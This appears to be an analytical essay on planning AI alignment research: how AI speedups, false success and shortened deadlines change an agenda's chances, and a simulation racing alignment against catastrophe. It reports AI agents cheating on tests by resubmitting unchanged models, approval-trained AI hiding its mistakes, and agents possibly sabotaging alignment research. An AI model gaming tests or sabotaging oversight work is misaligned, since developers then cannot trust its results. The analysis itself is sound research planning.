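The example agenda contains both kinds of work. Attempts at A and B produce measurable results on small models, so agents could plausibly speed them up soon. Formulating the problem requires more judgement, and the test at scale may depend on access to large models. If AI halved the time for A and B but not for the other two steps, the chance of success by month 36 would be 0.355, almost as high as if it halved the time for all four steps. But with a deadline of month 24, the chance would be 0.252 if AI sped up only A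 and B and 0.326 if it sped up all four, so the other two steps would matter more.

AI could also raise the chance of declared success without raising the chance of true success. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. AI researchers may also make unfamiliar mistakes and produce more work than people can check carefully. If these problems raised the share of flawed methods that pass the agenda's test from a quarter to three quarters, the chance of declared success would rise from 0.4375 to 0.5625, but a third of declared successes would be false.

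Chen, Wen and Kirchner found attempts to cheat on tests in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would give it a better score, just as a flawed method might pass a repeated test by luck. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence about agents that do.

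Finally, AI may bring the deadline closer. If it doubles the speed of both alignment research and the development of more capable AI, a deadline of month 36 becomes month 18, and the agenda's chance of meeting it is 0.252 again. If it makes AI development three times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, the deadline becomes month 12 and the chance falls to 0.180. Chen, Wen and Kirchner think alignment may well improve more slowly than capabilities, because some alignment failures appear only after days of work and researchers need many long runs to observe them.

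### A race between alignment and catastrophe

A planner can simulate both sides of this race together. An entry in an essay competition held by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, did so by adapting a 2021 model by Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of events that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. The adapted version also gives each event a duration. It runs thousands of simulations and records which of three outcomes comes first: a catastrophe caused by AI acting outside human control, an unrelated catastrophe, or successful alignment.

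The inputs came mainly from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. The median date for alignment was 2060, slightly later than the median of 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe. A model using only these medians would always put alignment too late, but about a fifth of the answers put alignment first. The simulation kept the survey's average probabilities and drew dates at random from the answers. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

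This shows that a model's structure can matter as much as its probabilities, but it is weak evidence about the actual risk. Part of the fall happens because another catastrophe comes first, which is not reassuring. The survey's creator also admits having no particular expertise in survey design and wording some questions ambiguously. Finally, people who expect rapid progress in AI might expect both alignment and catastrophe to come early, but if the simulation draws the two dates separately, it may combine one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe.

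The simulation's main limitation for planning research is that it treats alignment as a single step that, once complete, reduces the risk of out-of-control AI to zero. Its creator says this is probably not how alignment will happen. One exploratory version also allows for a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before anyone exposes it to dangerous situations. That version gives a lower risk, but its creator has little confidence in it. It also assumes the test works, so it leaves out false success.

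No published model seems to divide alignment research itself into branching steps, with a probability and a duration for each. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map the wider debate about AI risk in more detail, but remained incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues come close to a suitable outline. They examine a plan in which people and one generation of AI agents work together to align the next, and the process then repeats. They identify three ways the plan could fail: the agents might sabotage the research, the research might not produce a solution, or it might contain serious errors that nobody notices.

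A planner could draw these as three branches leaving each generation. If the developers know they have no solution, they can delay the next generation and try again. Sabotage and unnoticed errors could both lead to false success, and from there either to a correction or to irreversible failure. Bowkis and colleagues don't give a probability or a duration for any of these branches, and the planner would have to estimate both separately for each generation.
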